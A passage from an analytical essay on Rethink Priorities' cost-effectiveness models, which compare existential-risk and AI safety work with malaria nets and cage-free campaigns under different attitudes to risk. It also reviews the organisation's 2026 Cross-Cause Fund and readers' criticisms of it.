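| | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Expected value | REU | REU of own difference | Weighted-linear utility |
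|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | 2.5 | −8 | −8 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | 25 | 2 | 32 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | 130 | −16 | 100 |
| Scenario 8 | 90% | 55% | 3.5 | 422 | 63 | −130 | −100 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 | 130 | −500 | −500 |
| Cage-free campaigns | – | – | – | 1,132 | 1,300 | 790 | 630 |
| Cage-free, low welfare ranges | – | – | – | 73 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
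| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but Scenario 9 is far worse for someone averse to risk in the difference she makes, because 45% of its possible effects are harmful. Duffy says the two difference-making rules give approximately the same results. This holds for the projects likely to backfire but not for Scenario 7, which is worse than doing nothing under one rule and about six times as good as malaria nets under the other.

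A rough calculation shows why Scenario 7 is so close to breaking even. Its $100 million lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 basis point if things go well and raises it by about a third as much if they go badly. That gives the project roughly a 1-in-12,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1-in-330,000 chance of causing it, so it is 27 times as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it. To break even, this ratio has to be about 25 at k = 1.31 and about 240 at k = 1.54.

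If the same project could do no harm, it would be worth about 45 years per $1,000 at k = 1.31, more than twice as much as malaria nets. At k = 1.54, it would be worth between 5 and 6, less than the nets. A mildly risk-averse donor's choice therefore depends on a guess about the risk of backfiring. A moderately risk-averse donor should reject the project even if it can't backfire, because it is so unlikely to succeed.

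### A puzzle in the results for REU

In the published tables, aversion to bad outcomes for the world makes existential-risk work less attractive relative to malaria nets, although Duffy says in the companion study that this aversion makes it more attractive relative to the other causes. Scenario 7 is about 44 times as good as the nets by expected value, but only about six times as good in the REU column. In the main report, the long-lasting risky project falls from about 5,000 times as good as the nets to about 1,000 times.

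If extinction is unlikely and is the worst outcome, these ratios should rise, but by no more than a factor of k. The REU model has its own risk-neutral baseline, which the summary tables omit, so the fall may reflect differences between the models rather than risk aversion. We therefore can't determine how risk aversion about the state of the world affects the case for AI safety by comparing the expected-value and REU columns. The ranking within the REU column is more informative, but only if we trust that model's inputs.

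### Different attitudes, different projects

In her 2024 talk, Clatterbuck applies these results to the choice between projects on catastrophic risk. A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes has to watch for projects that could backfire, and shouldn't assume that extinction is the worst case. Her examples of worse outcomes include a miserable AI dictatorship and the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds. Such a donor might care more about the conditions in which humanity survives than about whether it survives.

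Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should look for projects that help even if no catastrophe is coming. Protective equipment and air filtration would reduce ordinary disease as well as the danger from an engineered pandemic, and it is hard to see how they could make such a pandemic more likely. Searching for dangerous viruses might have a higher expected value, but someone could use the findings to do harm.

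A donor who dislikes unknown probabilities should prefer projects that change one part of a system we understand. For example, we can predict fairly easily what a hospital will do with protective equipment, but the effects of changing a country's political system are much harder to predict. This donor should also fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

Clatterbuck suggests that AI governance and model evaluations look fairly safe under all three attitudes to risk. She considers a pause riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and thinks designing new agentic capabilities looks bad under most kinds of risk aversion. She calls this part of the talk speculative. Her rating of evaluations is especially open to doubt, because Schmied lists capability tests among the safety work that might speed up AI. Most AI safety projects are also easier to turn to harmful use than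 an air filter is.

### Coarse states and different baselines

The eight states in the REU model leave out most of what matters in a comparison with AI safety. In these states, an existential catastrophe either destroys the value of the future or doesn't happen, so the model includes neither a long miserable future nor a flourishing AI civilization. It therefore can't be used to test Pettigrew's argument or to determine whether preventing an AI takeover makes misery less likely. Rethink Priorities lists future suffering as a possible extension.

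The rules also use different baselines. The REU model assigns values to whole states of the world, while the weighted-linear model sets the value of everything the donor doesn't affect to zero, because Duffy thinks nobody can yet estimate it. One reader asked why the values from the REU model couldn't be used in both. Without a common baseline, we can't be sure whether two rules give different results because they treat risk differently or because one of them leaves out the rest of the world.

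Someone averse to outcome risk should compare everything that could happen under each option, without treating either option as the baseline. Suppose cage-free campaigns change how much land farms use, and this change is equally likely to raise or lower the suffering of wild animals by 1 unit. The campaigns might add a unit of suffering compared with doing nothing, but doing nothing might also add a unit compared with the campaigns. The possible increase is therefore not enough reason for a donor who wants to avoid the worst to oppose the campaigns.

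### Guesses and missing effects

Many of the inputs are guesses, and Rethink Priorities lists how they might bias the results. The companion study favors existential-risk work by assuming that every project does more good than harm on average and that a backfire does no more harm than a success does good. It favors the other causes by assuming that they have little chance of doing harm and that money spent on global health is certain to have some effect. Neither report considers how quickly returns diminish or how donors might combine causes.

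The models also count only direct effects. In a comment on the companion study, a reader estimated that the suffering of farmed animals cuts the value of the best health charities by about 9%, because the people those charities save will eat meat. The same reader estimated that the suffering of all farmed animals is 4.6 times the happiness of all humans. If that ratio were right and persisted, civilization would have negative total welfare, and preserving it as it is would make the total worse. Duffy avoids this problem by giving animals no weight when estimating the value of preventing extinction, but their welfare is the whole reason for funding cage-free campaigns, and a totalist must give it the same weight in both cases.

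Another difficulty is that DALYs measure health rather than well-being. Pain relief may greatly improve the well-being of someone dying of cancer but hardly change the number of DALYs.

### Objections to treating existential risk as one cause

Duffy's reports belong to a series called CURVE ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). *How bad would human extinction be?*, written by Arvo Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities as part of the same series, shows that the value of reducing existential risk by 0.01% depends heavily on assumptions about the future. In her talk, Clatterbuck reports that a future in which the danger is temporary and value then grows very fast is worth 110 million times as much as one in which danger and value stay constant. Muñoz Morán also finds that a project is worth much more if its effects last.

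A sympathetic review, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, accepts that existential-risk work may have astronomical value only in a few unlikely scenarios, but argues that the series focuses too narrowly on extinction. Preventing extinction once doesn't stop it from happening later, which limits how long the benefit lasts. But if the first advanced AI fixes who holds power, or early decisions about artificial sentience fix how trillions of digital minds will live, improving either outcome could have permanent effects. The review therefore recommends modeling specific projects rather than existential risk in general.

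This is a good objection, and it matters more for a risk-averse totalist than for an expected-value maximizer, because such work may prevent futures worse than extinction. Muñoz Morán replied to the reviewer that looking for lasting projects was one promising way forward.

The review also argues for giving each decision theory a probability and choosing the project with the highest average value across theories, but this argument is weaker. Someone who thinks risk-neutral expected value is the most likely theory will then favor existential-risk work, because that theory assigns it such a large value. But other theories can assign it an equally large negative value. If we treated the units in the first table of results as comparable across theories, giving one third of the weight to REU of one's own difference would reduce the average value of the long-lasting risky project to zero. We have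 no agreed way to compare units between theories, however, so the large numbers don't show whether existential-risk work is better or worse than the alternatives. Rethink Priorities has said it will instead calculate results under several theories and look for options that do well on all of them.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 the organization turned this research into a fund that divides donations between causes. Rethink Priorities (2026) describes a model of eight funds: two for health, three for animals, and one each for AI safety, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The model estimates each fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight risk profiles. These range from risk-neutral expected value, through discounting optimistic scenarios, to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harm.

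Each profile turns the range of a fund's possible effects into a single score, so the profile that emphasizes avoiding harm, as described, seems to concern harm the fund might do rather than how badly the world might turn out. That is close to difference-making risk aversion, and it doesn't represent the view of a totalist who wants to avoid the worst futures. Leaving out that view matters most if AI might lead to a long, miserable future.

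The model combines 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and concern for the future. It scores a fund under each worldview by multiplying the fund's effect in each period by the weight the worldview gives that period, then adding the results. A reader asked whether any weight above zero on effects more than 500 years away would outweigh everything else. Rethink Priorities replied that a meaningful weight does make the scores for catastrophic-risk funds very large, but that combining worldviews reduces this effect because some give the far future no weight.

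That is a reasonable compromise for a donor who is unsure about ethics. A convinced totalist gives every period full weight, so she considers worldviews that ignore the far future mistaken. She would learn more from running her worldview through Donor Compass, a public tool based on the same model, than from following the fund's overall split.

The fund's homepage lists the current share for each cause, including AI safety. The shares change as the researchers revise the inputs. The recommended split dates from May 18, 2026 and assumes a total budget of $200 million. The fund used the current split in its first distribution, of just over $700,000.

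Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a report on that distribution, describes an adjustment that the 2023 models lacked. Under worldviews that take a near-term AI catastrophe seriously, the adjustment discounts all funds that don't directly address AI, because a catastrophe could cut short the good they do. If a program's benefits arrive in 20 years and there is a 10% chance that AI will have killed everyone by then, the program loses 10% of its expected value. The discount favors AI safety, but much less than the weight on the far future does.

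Readers have also criticized the new model. One complained to Rethink Priorities that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that nobody on it seemed to have a special interest in global health. The organization has also received grants from groups behind several of the funds it recommends. It says it plays no part in their grant decisions and makes its own estimates of how much good they do. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied to the concern about bias that no group in the field is unbiased, which is why the organization publishes its assumptions.

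Another reader objected that the quiz in Donor Compass offers no option between giving animals no moral weight and giving a shrimp 0.1% of the weight of a human. If moral weight were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp would count for about a millionth of a human. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that users can enter their own weights in the advanced mode.

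The inputs on animals also remain rough. The researchers estimated how many hens each dollar helps by averaging two figures, after cutting one of them by 70% to allow for diminishing returns. When asked about this, Rethink Priorities called the 70% a rough guess.

Several of the 2023 assumptions relevant to AI are now out of date. Duffy's models treated existential risk as a single danger, while the 2026 model assesses AI safety separately from nuclear and biological risks. The companion study applied each project's effect to the total risk over as much as 180 years and ignored when the danger would arrive. If most of the danger from AI comes in the next few decades, work that takes effect after that may be too late. The study also assumed that population and quality of life would stay near their current levels. That assumption was cautious in 2023 but now seems risky, because it implies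 that AI will change very little for more than a century. The range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion is at least as old and predates the current generation of AI systems, so it is a poor guide to what money can achieve now.
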